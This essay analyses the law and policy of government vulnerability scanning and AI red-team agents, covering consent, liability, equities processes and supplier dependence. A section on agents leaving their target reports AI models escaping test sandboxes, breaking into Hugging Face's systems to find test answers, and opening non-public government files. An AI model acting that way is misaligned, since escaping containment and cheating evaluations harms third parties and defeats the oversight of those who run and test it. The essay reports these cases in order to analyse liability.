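European data protection law, like British computer misuse law, does not treat silence as consent. Opting out is better understood as a right to object to scanning that the agency does on another basis, such as a statute or the implied permission to read a public page. The right is useful only to owners who know about the scan.

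A regulated company that knows about the scanner may still not feel able to refuse it. Suppose the water regulator invites every company to accept an AI agent, and a small company would rather not. It doesn't have to accept, but the same regulator will soon decide how much it can charge its customers. Under European data protection law, an imbalance of power between a public authority and an individual is a reason to doubt that consent is free. That rule protects people, not companies, but the water company is under similar pressure.

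A company's consent to scanning is meaningful if it can refuse without the regulator finding out or penalizing it. If the regulator keeps a record of refusals, the scheme is in effect compulsory, but it lacks the safeguards that a compulsory scheme would have to include.

Germany's June bill was more open about compulsion. It required operators of critical installations to run systems that detect attacks and to automatically send the BSI information from them, including information about vulnerabilities. Operators who failed to do so could be fined. This lets the state see inside a network without scanning it, and the operators at least know what the law demands and can challenge it.

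American constitutional law also distinguishes between requesting access and compelling it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to get a neutral official to review the demand before facing a penalty. The court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, which it listed as liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Water supply is heavily regulated, but it is not on that list. A law that forced American water companies to admit a scanner would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if a company could object to a judge first.

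### Acting without a yes

The first argument for scanning without consent is that infected machines harm other people. A camera infected with Mirai can help knock a hospital's website offline while still working for its owner, who may never notice. An owner's right to control a machine doesn't include a right to let criminals use it against others. Owners may also be impossible to reach, or may ignore every message, as many of the NOTICE volunteers would have done.

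This argument is strong for infected machines but weaker for vulnerable ones, because attackers never use most published flaws and the harm may never happen. The laws in the table broadly follow this difference. They let agencies look for vulnerable machines and warn the owners, but allow deletion and alteration only on machines that an intruder already controls.

AI makes that line harder to defend. Schebitz (2026), in *Aktive Cyberabwehr*, quotes Daniela Ludwig of the German interior ministry, who argues that prevention alone is no longer enough, partly because AI makes weaknesses faster to find and easier to attack. If attackers can use a new flaw within hours, an agency that waits for an infection will often be too late. Customers who lose their supply had no say in when the water company patched its gateway. But a fast repair is also riskier, because nobody has had time to test the patch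 with the pumps. An agreement signed in advance would let the agency act just as fast. For owners who never sign, the provider could temporarily block outside access to the login page. That would still cut off the engineers, but it would change nothing on the gateway and would be easy to reverse.

The claim that owners cannot be reached is much more convincing for home routers and cameras than for important systems. Germany requires operators of critical infrastructure to register a contact, and the US agency CISA can subpoena a provider to identify a customer. A state that has not tried such measures has a poor excuse for scanning important systems without their owners' permission.

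One objection is based on property rights. A server belongs to its owner, who alone knows what depends on it, and an official who changes it remotely may break something. Defenders of the FBI's operations can answer that the law has long let firefighters break down a door to stop a fire from spreading. That comparison is strongest for small interventions, such as deleting one file at a known location or sending a tested command. It is much weaker for installing a new version of the software, which changes how the machine behaves for its legitimate users.

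Scanning raises more privacy concerns once the scanner logs in to a device. A successful password check on a home camera lets the tester watch the room, even if the tester logs out at once. NICT's promise not to look and the minister's approval of its plan address this concern, but the camera's owner cannot check whether NICT keeps its promise. A version check raises little privacy concern because the page it reads is public.

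In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and requires warrants to describe in detail what the government will search. Reading a public login page is probably not a search. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and a version check reveals less than those photographs did. Getting past a password is almost certainly a search, and the FBI addressed that problem by seeking a judge's approval.

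Relying on warrants has weaknesses. Nobody argues the owners' side before the judge, one application can cover hundreds of machines, and an owner who learns of the search months later cannot undo it. The warrants were defensible because the FBI could state exactly which file it would delete or which command it would send. It could not have been that specific about an AI agent told to find its own way into a network, because the agent would decide where to look only after it was inside.

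## Who is liable when a scan does harm or a warning is ignored?

A scan can do harm even when permission makes it lawful. It can crash a machine, miss the flaw an intruder later uses, or reach a system nobody agreed to test. A warning can also hurt an owner who ignores it, because it shows that the owner knew about the flaw. Under present rules, most of these losses would stay with the water company or its customers.

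### The scan breaks something

Industrial controllers are among the machines a scan is most likely to break. Duggan (2005), in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents. In two of them, the tester had only run a ping sweep, which asks each address in turn whether a machine is there. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm came out of standby and swung through 180 degrees, but the person in the room was out of its reach. Another sweep froze a system that made computer chips and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

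Brian Proctor of the security firm Frenos tells a similar story in SecurityWeek's *Real-World ICS Security Tales From the Trenches*. A compliance officer at a power plant insisted on scanning the turbine network, and both turbines stopped two minutes and 11 seconds later. This is one man's recollection, but Duggan's explanation makes it plausible. Controllers stay in service much longer than office computers, so a burst of requests can overwhelm their old processors and slow networks. Careless programming may also go unnoticed for years until a scanner sends messages that the controller doesn't usually receive. For this reason, *Threat Hunt Plan*, the consultancy 1898 & Co.'s guide to looking for attacks on one maker's controllers, rules out active scanning of any that are in use.

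Duggan recommends that testers read the network equipment's own records, trace cables, listen to traffic without adding to it, or scan a duplicate system. If they test a live system, people who can run it by hand should be there. These precautions have been public since 2005, so an agency that ignored them would struggle to argue that a crash was unforeseeable.

A version check from the internet carries less risk, because any exposed machine already receives scans from many strangers. But those scans also make it hard to prove who caused any damage. If an exposed controller stopped, its owner would have to show that the state's request caused the failure and not somebody else's. The NCSC publishes its scanning addresses, which would help the owner identify its requests.

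In English law, a public body that carelessly breaks a pump is liable much as a private firm would be, because it has made matters worse, but a body that merely fails to help is usually not liable. The UK Supreme Court's judgment summary, *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)* (2024), calls this distinction fundamental.

The case shows how narrowly the court reads "making matters worse". A driver named Kendall crashed on black ice and tried to flag down other drivers to warn them. The police came, an ambulance crew took care of Kendall, and the police later left with the ice still there. Another driver then lost control on it, and Mr Tindall died in the collision. His widow argued that the police had worsened the danger by displacing Kendall, but the court disagreed. *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, an academic note on the case, points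 out that Kendall had not told the police call handler about his warnings.

English law also limits which losses a claimant can recover. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal it could not melt during the power cut. So if a careless test stopped the water company's pumps, a local brewery might be able to claim for a spoiled batch, but not for the beer it could not brew while the water was off.

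Owners who sign up for the NCSC's services give up most such claims. The NCSC's *Terms and Conditions*, which cover Early Warning and the other services on MyNCSC, exclude the agency's liability even for its own negligence, and specifically for lost profits and regulators' fines. The agency remains liable for fraud, and for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, the exclusion holds only if it is reasonable. The NCSC argues that it is, because the service is free and voluntary, and owners know their own systems and can buy insurance.

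Those are good reasons for a service that sends emails. They would be weaker for an AI agent that changes settings, and much weaker if a regulator had pressed the company to accept it. The exclusion binds only the organisation that agreed to it, so it would not stop a claim by the brewery, or by an owner included in the national scan without being asked. The NCSC can also insist on confidential arbitration, so other members might never hear about an accident.

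In the United States, sovereign immunity long prevented injured people from suing the federal government, as Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. The Act, passed in 1946, makes the government liable for its employees' negligence where a private person would be. Its main exception protects officials' exercise of discretion, even if they abuse it (Advocate Magazine, *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception*). According to LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts*, Congress wanted this exception to stop judges from second-guessing policy decisions through lawsuits.

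A decision to scan water companies, or to look for one flaw before another, is a policy decision of this kind, but breaking a binding safety rule is not. Midpage's *Daniel Kim v. United States* describes how an appeals court let a claim over a dangerous tree in a national park go ahead because a directive had required staff to act on known hazards. So if CISA had a written rule that scanners must skip industrial controllers, and an employee ignored it, a utility could probably sue. Without such a rule, the government could argue that the choice to scan them was discretionary. An agency can therefore reduce its legal exposure by writing fewer binding safety rules, even though owners need more of them. Congress could prevent this by putting the basic precautions into law.

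### The scan misses the flaw

Suppose the water company receives a clean report and cancels a test it had planned to buy. A month later an intruder gets in with the contractor's unchanged password, which a version check could not have found.

English law would normally treat this as a failure to help. 39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) lists three exceptions, which apply when a public body has special control over the danger, prevents someone else from dealing with it, or takes on responsibility for protecting the claimant. The company might argue that the free scan had displaced its paid test. But after Tindall it would probably have to show that the agency knew or should have known this would happen, and the NCSC tells members to assess their security independently.

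Responsibility is the more promising argument, but a disclaimer can defeat it. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person who gives careless information can be liable to somebody who relies on it. The bank still won, because it had given its reference "without responsibility". The NCSC similarly makes members acknowledge that it is not taking responsibility for the security of their systems. Under its terms for Web Check, the website scanner it is withdrawing, results are valid only at the moment it provides them.

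CISA's *Notification*, a notice about the information on its website and in its emails, disclaims the government's and its contractors' liability for negligence and for reliance on that information. American law protects the government here even without a notice. In United States v. Neustadt (1961), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple who had paid too much for a house after relying on a careless federal inspection. It held that the Tort Claims Act excludes claims of misrepresentation. But in Indian Towing v. United States (1955), the Court allowed a claim after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark and a barge ran aground. The Coast Guard had chosen to run the light and led sailors to rely on it, so it had to maintain the light with reasonable care.

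A report that misses a flaw is like the careless inspection, while a scanner that stopped during a government shutdown without anyone telling its members would be more like the lighthouse.

It seems roughly right that the agency should not be liable for every flaw it misses. If it had to pay for each one, it would send a warning about anything suspicious, and the company's technician already has more warnings than one person can handle. The agency should be liable for a false account of what it tested, because an owner cannot judge a clean report without knowing what the scanner looked for.

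### The owner does nothing

A notification creates dated evidence that a company knew about a weakness. In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, an American credit bureau, and many other companies to a critical flaw in Apache Struts, software for building web applications. Equifax told its staff to install the patch, but they missed one system, and the company's own scan failed to find it. Intruders then took data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission, which relied on the alert in its complaint.

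A general bulletin is weaker evidence against an owner than a message that names the owner's device. *When the Advisory Arrives First* (2026), by the security firm IOActive, examines the attacks on more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July. Federal agencies had been warning about attacks on industrial controllers since April and had updated their advisory four days before the Minnesota attacks. Investigators have not identified the weakness the attackers used or established any link between the attacks and the advisory. Anyone suing one of these utilities would have to show that following the advisory would have prevented the harm. A small utility could also plausibly argue that it lacked the engineers to act on every bulletin, but that excuse would be less convincing if CISA had called the utility about its own gateway.

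Customers would find it hard to sue a hacked British company for negligence, because a company that fails to keep out a hacker has usually failed to prevent harm rather than caused it. In Warren v DSG Retail (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against a hacked retailer, leaving him to rely on data protection law. If an intruder changed a water company's chemical dosing and customers fell ill, their claim would probably be stronger, because the company itself had supplied the water.

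Data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk, and a regulator can treat an ignored warning as a sign of carelessness. In 2025 Britain's Information Commissioner fined the outsourcing firm Capita £14 million over a breach that affected 6.6 million people. Capita had not fixed one of the weaknesses, although staff or testers had flagged it at least three times. Contact with the NCSC can also count in an owner's favour. In the same year the Commissioner reduced a fine on Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, partly because the company had worked with the agency after an attack.

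A company's insurance cover depends on what it tells its insurer. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose the important facts that its senior managers know or that a reasonable search would reveal. The company may therefore have to disclose a warning that only the technician has seen. If it innocently left out the warning and the insurer would have charged £10,000 instead of £5,000, the insurer can pay half of each claim. If the omission was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse to pay anything. Some policies also reduce cover for attacks through old flaws. Chubb has offered terms that make the customer bear a growing share of the loss once a patch has been available for more than 45 days.

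A warning about a vulnerable gateway doesn't usually create a duty to report anything, because nobody has yet broken in. But a company alerted that one of its machines is contacting a criminal server would have to investigate. If it found that an intruder had reached personal data, it would normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner.

### Keeping a warning from being used against its recipient

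These consequences encourage repairs, but they may also convince an owner that it is safer not to know. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses this. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the Act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. Those signs can include a vulnerability. Federal and state authorities may not use the shared information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, although they can use it when writing new security rules. The Act also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and creates no duty to act on a warning.

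The Act covers what a company shares, which may not include what CISA finds by scanning it. CISA (2022) therefore protects users of its services under a separate programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which restricts the public disclosure of submitted information and its use in civil lawsuits and regulation.

Neither law stops a regulator from asking the company directly for its scan results. *Cyber Hygiene Services*, from the Puerto Rico Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, explains that CISA does not send scan results to the office. But the insurance businesses the office licenses must report their own results twice a year, whichever scanner they use, and the office shows them which page of CISA's report to copy from.

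The 2015 Act has also become unreliable. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only briefly, in temporary funding laws. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that industry groups want it extended to 2035. A long renewal has bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants it to limit government pressure over online speech.

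The lapses seem to have done less damage than their critics feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. A small utility joining for the first time is more likely to hesitate than a company that already shares and has lawyers and established habits.

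British participants have weaker legal protection. The NCSC is exempt from freedom-of-information disclosure, and it asks members to refer any request about its information to the agency instead of replying. But members agree that it may share their own information with other parts of government, public bodies and relevant third parties for security purposes, and they accept a marking that lets recipients circulate it within their sector. In a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner, the NCSC promised not to pass on what an organisation tells it in confidence without consent. Because this agreement is between two public bodies, an owner cannot enforce it as easily as a statute.

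Barring regulators from ever using a notification as evidence would go too far, because mentioning fines persuaded more owners to act in the German privacy trial. It would be better for regulators to ignore a notification if the owner fixed the weakness, or recorded a good reason for waiting, within 14 days. Otherwise, they could use it as evidence. The period would have to be shorter for flaws that attackers are already using.

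### The agent leaves its target

In 2026 AI models under test entered real companies' systems. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), by Mario Vuksan of the security firm ReversingLabs, lists several cases. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the tool that let them install software. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models, after a mistake in test setup left the models connected to the internet. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the agency that runs the site did not learn of this until 10 September.

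OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the test environment was the main barrier. A state's red agent would be in the same position, because it could not test defences if it refused to attack.

If an NCSC agent went from the water company's gateway into the contractor's server and damaged it, the contractor could sue the government. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for wrongs by its servants, but software is not a servant, so the contractor would have to show that an official had been careless in setting up or watching the agent. After the incidents of 2026, no operator could plausibly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. But an agency might not have been careless if it had used the best available containment and lost control through a flaw nobody knew about. The contractor would then bear the loss, even though it had never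 agreed to a test.

American law leaves a similar gap. LSU Law Center notes that the federal government is liable only if it is at fault, even for extremely dangerous activities. The Tort Claims Act also excludes injuries in foreign countries, so the owner of a German server could not sue under it for harm done by an American agent. If a private firm ran the agent for the government, the injured owner would have to sue the firm, which might argue that it had only followed official instructions.

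The water company could be liable too. Under the NCSC's terms for Web Check, a member guarantees that it has authority to have each listed system scanned and that the scan will not infringe anyone else's rights. That guarantee is fair for a tool that scans only the addresses the member enters, but it would be unfair for an agent that chooses its own route, because only the operator could have stopped it.

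Victims can't bring any of these claims if they never learn of the harm. The Australian agency took about three months to learn of an intrusion by OpenAI's agent, and the state would hold the logs of its own agents. The law should require an agency to tell every affected owner within a few days and hand over the relevant part of the log.

### Who should pay?

Contino and Kuersten describe two purposes of liability, to deter people from causing harm and to compensate those they injure. Immunity for the scanning agency would serve neither. It might prevent some attacks by encouraging the agency to scan more widely, but it would also leave the utility to pay for the damage when an unannounced test breaks an old controller. Owners who understood this would opt out, and those with the most fragile equipment would have the most reason to.

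Making the AI supplier liable for damage would give it a reason to build models that stay within their limits. But the agency chooses the target, the tools and the hour, and a supplier cannot make up for a decision to test a live pump controller at night. A supplier that bore all the liability might charge much more or refuse to provide a model with its safeguards off. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, would help only individuals, so a householder could claim for damaged property but a water company could not claim for a stopped pump.

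An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. If the agency indemnified the water company, the agency would have a reason to test carefully, provided the money came from the scanning programme's own budget and not from general taxation. The company might then become careless about naming its fragile machines, so it should lose part of its cover if it concealed one. Indemnifying the supplier would weaken its reason to be careful, because it would no longer pay for its own mistakes. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act generally prevents agencies from making open-ended promises of either kind unless Congress authorises them.

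A compensation fund pays for harm without anyone having to establish who was at fault. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose, because the injuries are rare, the benefits are widespread and fault is hard to prove. Damage from scanning is similar in many ways. In the earlier example, 2,930 exploit tests would disable about three devices. If we assume each failure costs £20,000, a charge of about £20 a test would cover all three. But a flat charge does little to encourage care, and a scan that shut down one power station could empty the fund.

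The best arrangement would probably combine these. The agency would pay for direct damage up to a fixed limit without the owner having to prove negligence, and owners would have to prove it to claim more. Owners who had never agreed to a test would have no limit on their claims. The agency could recover the money from the supplier if the agent had broken a technical restriction that the supplier had guaranteed. Because the agency decides what to scan, making it pay first would give it a financial reason to ask about old controllers before it starts.

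## Could the scanner be captured or turned to other uses?

Compensation deals with accidents, but a scanner can also do harm while working as designed if an intelligence agency, a regulator, an AI supplier, political leaders or a thief uses it for another purpose.

How much someone would gain by capturing the scanner depends on how far it reaches. Britain's checks of software versions record only what any visitor could see. A red agent's records from inside the water company would include the contractor's password, the route from the billing office to the pumps and a list of repairs not yet made.

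### Flaws that an intelligence agency might keep

GCHQ collects intelligence partly by getting into other people's computers, which is easier when their software has unfixed flaws. The NCSC, whose job is to get flaws fixed, is part of GCHQ.

The national scan raises this conflict only slightly, because it looks for published flaws that the software's makers already know about. But an AI agent might find a flaw in the water company's gateway that its maker doesn't know about. GCHQ could tell the maker, who could then issue a patch to every customer, or it could keep quiet and use the flaw against a foreign target that uses the same product. If it kept quiet, the NCSC could hardly explain the danger to the water company.

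Governments use an equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. When GCHQ (2018) published Britain's, it acknowledged that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". Officials start from the view that disclosure is in the national interest, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the office that oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers. Under the test in IPCO's *The Equities Process*, keeping a flaw secret must have a "clear and overriding" benefit to national security. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider the flaw first, then an Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes a third committee and a review of every decision within 12 months.

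The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the process, at first at the request of GCHQ's director and since December 2022 under regulations. After two visits in 2019, the Commissioner's office reported that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it assessed their combined risk over time. Keeping each flaw secret may look justified even when the secrets together leave many of the country's systems open to attack. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community.

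The American process gives more departments a say, including the Treasury and Commerce, although the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, runs its secretariat. Its charter, published in 2017, also allows options between full disclosure and secrecy. Officials can advise some owners on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, so a utility might be told to close its gateway's login page to outsiders, but not why. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise discloses flaws by default and keeps a few secret, according to its *Responsible release principles*.

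EternalBlue shows the harm that can follow when a government keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA hacking tool exploited a mistake in the way Windows shares files, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and advertised them for sale. According to Lawfare, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw once it was clear that the group had a copy of the tool, and Microsoft issued a patch before the group released the collection. In May 2017, two months after the patch, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread and disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England. Earlier disclosure would have given the trusts years to install the patch, though some might still not have done so.

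The same Lawfare essay infers that GCHQ leans towards keeping flaws secret but discloses one when somebody else seems to have found it. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan's guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites earlier RAND research that found secret exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. AI makes GCHQ's policy riskier because, if many attackers can now point a model at the same software, GCHQ has less reason to assume that it alone knows about a flaw.

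China has connected defence and espionage much more closely. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, usually before a patch exists. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that researchers may not share the details with any foreign organisation except the product's maker, and finds no evidence that the policy changed around the launch of Claude Mythos Preview.

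Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports go. The ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to the national emergency response team, whose job is defensive. But that team shares its database with partners, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a company that has worked for the army. The security ministry also runs its own database, and 151 companies supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso think the security ministry almost certainly assesses these flaws for use in attacks.

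Their research shows who can see the reports, but not what happened to any particular one. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and thought the rule was the likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional advisory commission USCC, goes further and concludes that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Britain compels no such reports, and its default is disclosure. The Chinese case is still a warning, because a defensive database can help attackers without anyone misusing it if an emergency response team shares it with the wrong partners.

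Ian Levy of the NCSC anticipated this suspicion when he announced the national scan. Rowe quotes him as saying that the NCSC was not looking for British vulnerabilities "for some other, nefarious purpose", and that being part of an intelligence agency obliged it to be more open than commercial scanners. TechRadar reports that the NCSC also promised to explain the scan's purpose and scope, and to audit its own activity so that it could deal with reports of misconduct.

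An outsider can check part of this. The water company's technician can search the gateway's log for the NCSC's two published addresses and compare the requests with the official description. A researcher could put a decoy server online and record everything the scanner sends, which would reveal any attempt to guess a password. But neither could tell whether a GCHQ analyst had searched the stored replies, or whether GCHQ also scans from addresses it does not publish. This matters little for version checks, since GCHQ could buy much the same data from a commercial firm, but it would matter a great deal for internal scans.

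### From warning owners to policing them

Officials other than regulators could also use a record made to warn owners. The police, for example, might want to know who runs a particular server. Some of these uses may be good, but the owner agreed only to a warning.

India's emergency response team, CERT-In, is a coordinating body that has acquired wide powers to demand data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to report incidents within six hours of noticing them. Organisations must also keep 180 days of system logs in India and produce them on demand. VPN, cloud and virtual-server companies must register their subscribers and keep the information for five years, which led several consumer VPN firms to withdraw their Indian servers. India introduced these rules openly, and the data comes from companies, not from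 scans. The directions show how far a defensive body's reach can grow, but they are not evidence that India has misused the data.

Britain has also dropped a limit on how its agencies collect data. A 2018 code of practice told them not to invite telecoms companies to hand over communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, by relying on exemptions from data protection law. MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ interpreted the rule more loosely. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner concluded that both had made an error when they arranged to get data from companies, but he found merit in their argument that strict compliance was unworkable. The code that took effect in June 2025 omits the rule.

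The agencies' argument may well have been right, but owners who had relied on that rule would have lost it. Parliament can approve a new code in a single vote but cannot amend it, so limits on the scanner's data would be safer in an Act. The US subpoena law is a partial model because it ties the use of the customer's details to delivering a warning and sets a deadline for destroying them. An Act should also bind whoever receives the data, or the limits will stop applying once the data is transferred.

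Even a strict Act would need an exception for serious crime, because an agent that searches office files for passwords may come across evidence of one, and no government would promise to ignore it. The law could let the agency pass on what it found by accident but forbid any search aimed at finding such evidence. Somebody outside the agency would need access to the agent's command log to check whether a discovery was accidental.

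### Depending on a few AI companies

Only a few companies make the strongest models, and the NCSC accepts that government cannot build Cyber Shield alone. Tuncdogan argues that the country therefore risks becoming strategically dependent on its suppliers. A supplier can change its prices or safety rules, and export controls can cut off access. A scanner would also send the supplier sensitive material, such as source code and system plans, so the supplier's security, staff and future owners would become matters of national security.

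Governments, more than suppliers, caused the disputes of 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A decision in Washington would presumably have stopped a British scanner built on either withdrawn model for nearly three weeks, along with any gateway patching the model was doing.

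In a separate dispute, Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

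That reasoning applies to any model that a company can alter after a customer has come to rely on it. A British water company has the same reason to worry about a scanner that runs on an American firm's servers. But a supplier's conditions can also protect owners, because a company that refuses to let its model be used for mass surveillance makes it harder for a government to turn a scanner into a surveillance tool.

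Tuncdogan's remedy is a platform under British control that can switch between models. It would send less sensitive work to the best commercial systems and keep secret code on government-run models, so no supplier would see everything. The government's own tests partly support this. When GC3's teams searched published code, the choice of model mattered less than the process around it, so switching models might not reduce performance much. The model matters more when attacking a whole network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range, which its successors completed, so a fallback model one generation behind might be no use for that work.

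Using several suppliers also gives little protection if the same government can restrict them all. The platform therefore needs at least one model whose files the state holds, because nobody can withdraw a model already running on the user's own machines.

### When politics changes the agency

As a civilian agency, CISA doesn't have GCHQ's conflict between espionage and defence, but it has still been drawn into politics. Its first director, Chris Krebs, called the 2020 election the most secure in American history, and President Trump, who falsely claims to have won it, dismissed him. In early 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs. Around the same time, CBS News reported, CISA's acting director began a review of every position and programme related to election security, going back to Trump's first term.

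CISA then stopped about $10 million a year in funding for the information-sharing centre for state and local governments and its counterpart for election offices, according to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026). The election centre now charges for membership and has less than a fifth of its former members. During the staff cuts of 2025, some CISA employees reportedly moved to immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). In May 2026 the White House was proposing to cut up to 766 more posts, while CISA's acting director was telling staff that the agency would hire more than 300 people, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA also lacked early access to Mythos Preview, although other agencies had it.

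The administration says CISA was political under President Biden. A spokesman told Votebeat that the agency had gone beyond its legal authority, into "electioneering and censorship", and had now returned to its core mission. Republicans had long objected to its work with social media companies on election misinformation. On either account, a change of president changed the agency's purpose, and an owner who signs up for scanning cannot know who will run the scanner in four years.

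Some owners have already drawn that conclusion. Local election officials across the political spectrum told NPR that they were withholding voter data or security information from the federal government because they feared how it might use them (Parks, 2026, *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*). One of them, Matt Crane, who leads the association of Colorado's county clerks, distrusted the federal role in 2017, but the clear limits that CISA's early leaders set won him over, and he later worked for the agency as a contractor. He now discourages his members from sharing anything. Three election-technology companies also told Votebeat that they had cut back what they share, and some companies fear that officials could use information about their weaknesses against them.

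Neither report describes a case in which officials used CISA's scan results against an owner. But the service is opt-in, so the fear of misuse alone can deter owners from signing up. CISA says it still scans election offices' systems on request, but it did not tell NPR how many had used its services since Trump returned to office. A water utility owned by a city in dispute with the White House might hesitate to sign up because of the same fear.

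Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida who chaired the election centre, suggests handing the scanning to an agency with more independent leadership, such as the US Election Assistance Commission, whose members come from both parties. That would make it harder for one official to redirect the scanner quickly. A president could still propose cuts or leave posts empty, and CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump's second term began. A second public scanner might protect owners better. In Georgia the state's emergency management agency does much of the scanning for election offices, so an office that distrusts Washington can still use the state's service.

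### A list worth stealing

In January 2024 an intruder got into two of CISA's own systems through a VPN gateway made by Ivanti, the same type of device as the water company's. CISA had issued an emergency order about flaws in the product on 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, and its director later wrote that the agency had quickly complied with its own order.

One of the systems held security plans and vulnerability assessments from high-risk chemical plants, along with personal details of 506,191 people the plants had submitted for checks against terrorist lists. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the intruder installed a hidden control program on the gateway and used it several times over two days, but that investigators found no sign of stolen data. But according to the government's notice to Congress, which Senator Grassley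 (2025) published, the system was so old and recorded so little that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA had encrypted the personal data. It kept copies of the keys in the same environment, but believes the intruder could not see them.

The law authorising the chemical programme had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. CISA presumably kept the records in case Congress renewed the law. If the agency had deleted them, there would have been far less to steal.

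A second lapse involved CISA's passwords. For almost six months, a contractor left dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public folder on GitHub, including administrators' keys to three of its cloud servers. The security firm GitGuardian, which scans GitHub for such mistakes, sent nine automated alerts that went unanswered, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site that finally reached the agency. CISA missed the alerts partly because it had no clear channel for reports about its own systems. After the news site reached it, CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel many of the keys. Its logs showed no exposure of customer data.

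A thief would gain little from the results of version checks, which anyone can repeat, but far more from the results of scans inside networks. With those results and an AI agent, an attacker could begin attacking hundreds of companies in one night, before the agency had worked out which ones to warn.

Deleting results quickly is the best protection against the scanner being captured or turned to other uses. The NCSC's published description of its scan gives no retention period. The NCSC could delete the details for each machine soon after the next scan and keep only national totals, which are enough to track how fast owners repair a flaw. Investigators of a later break-in would lose some history unless the owner had kept a copy.

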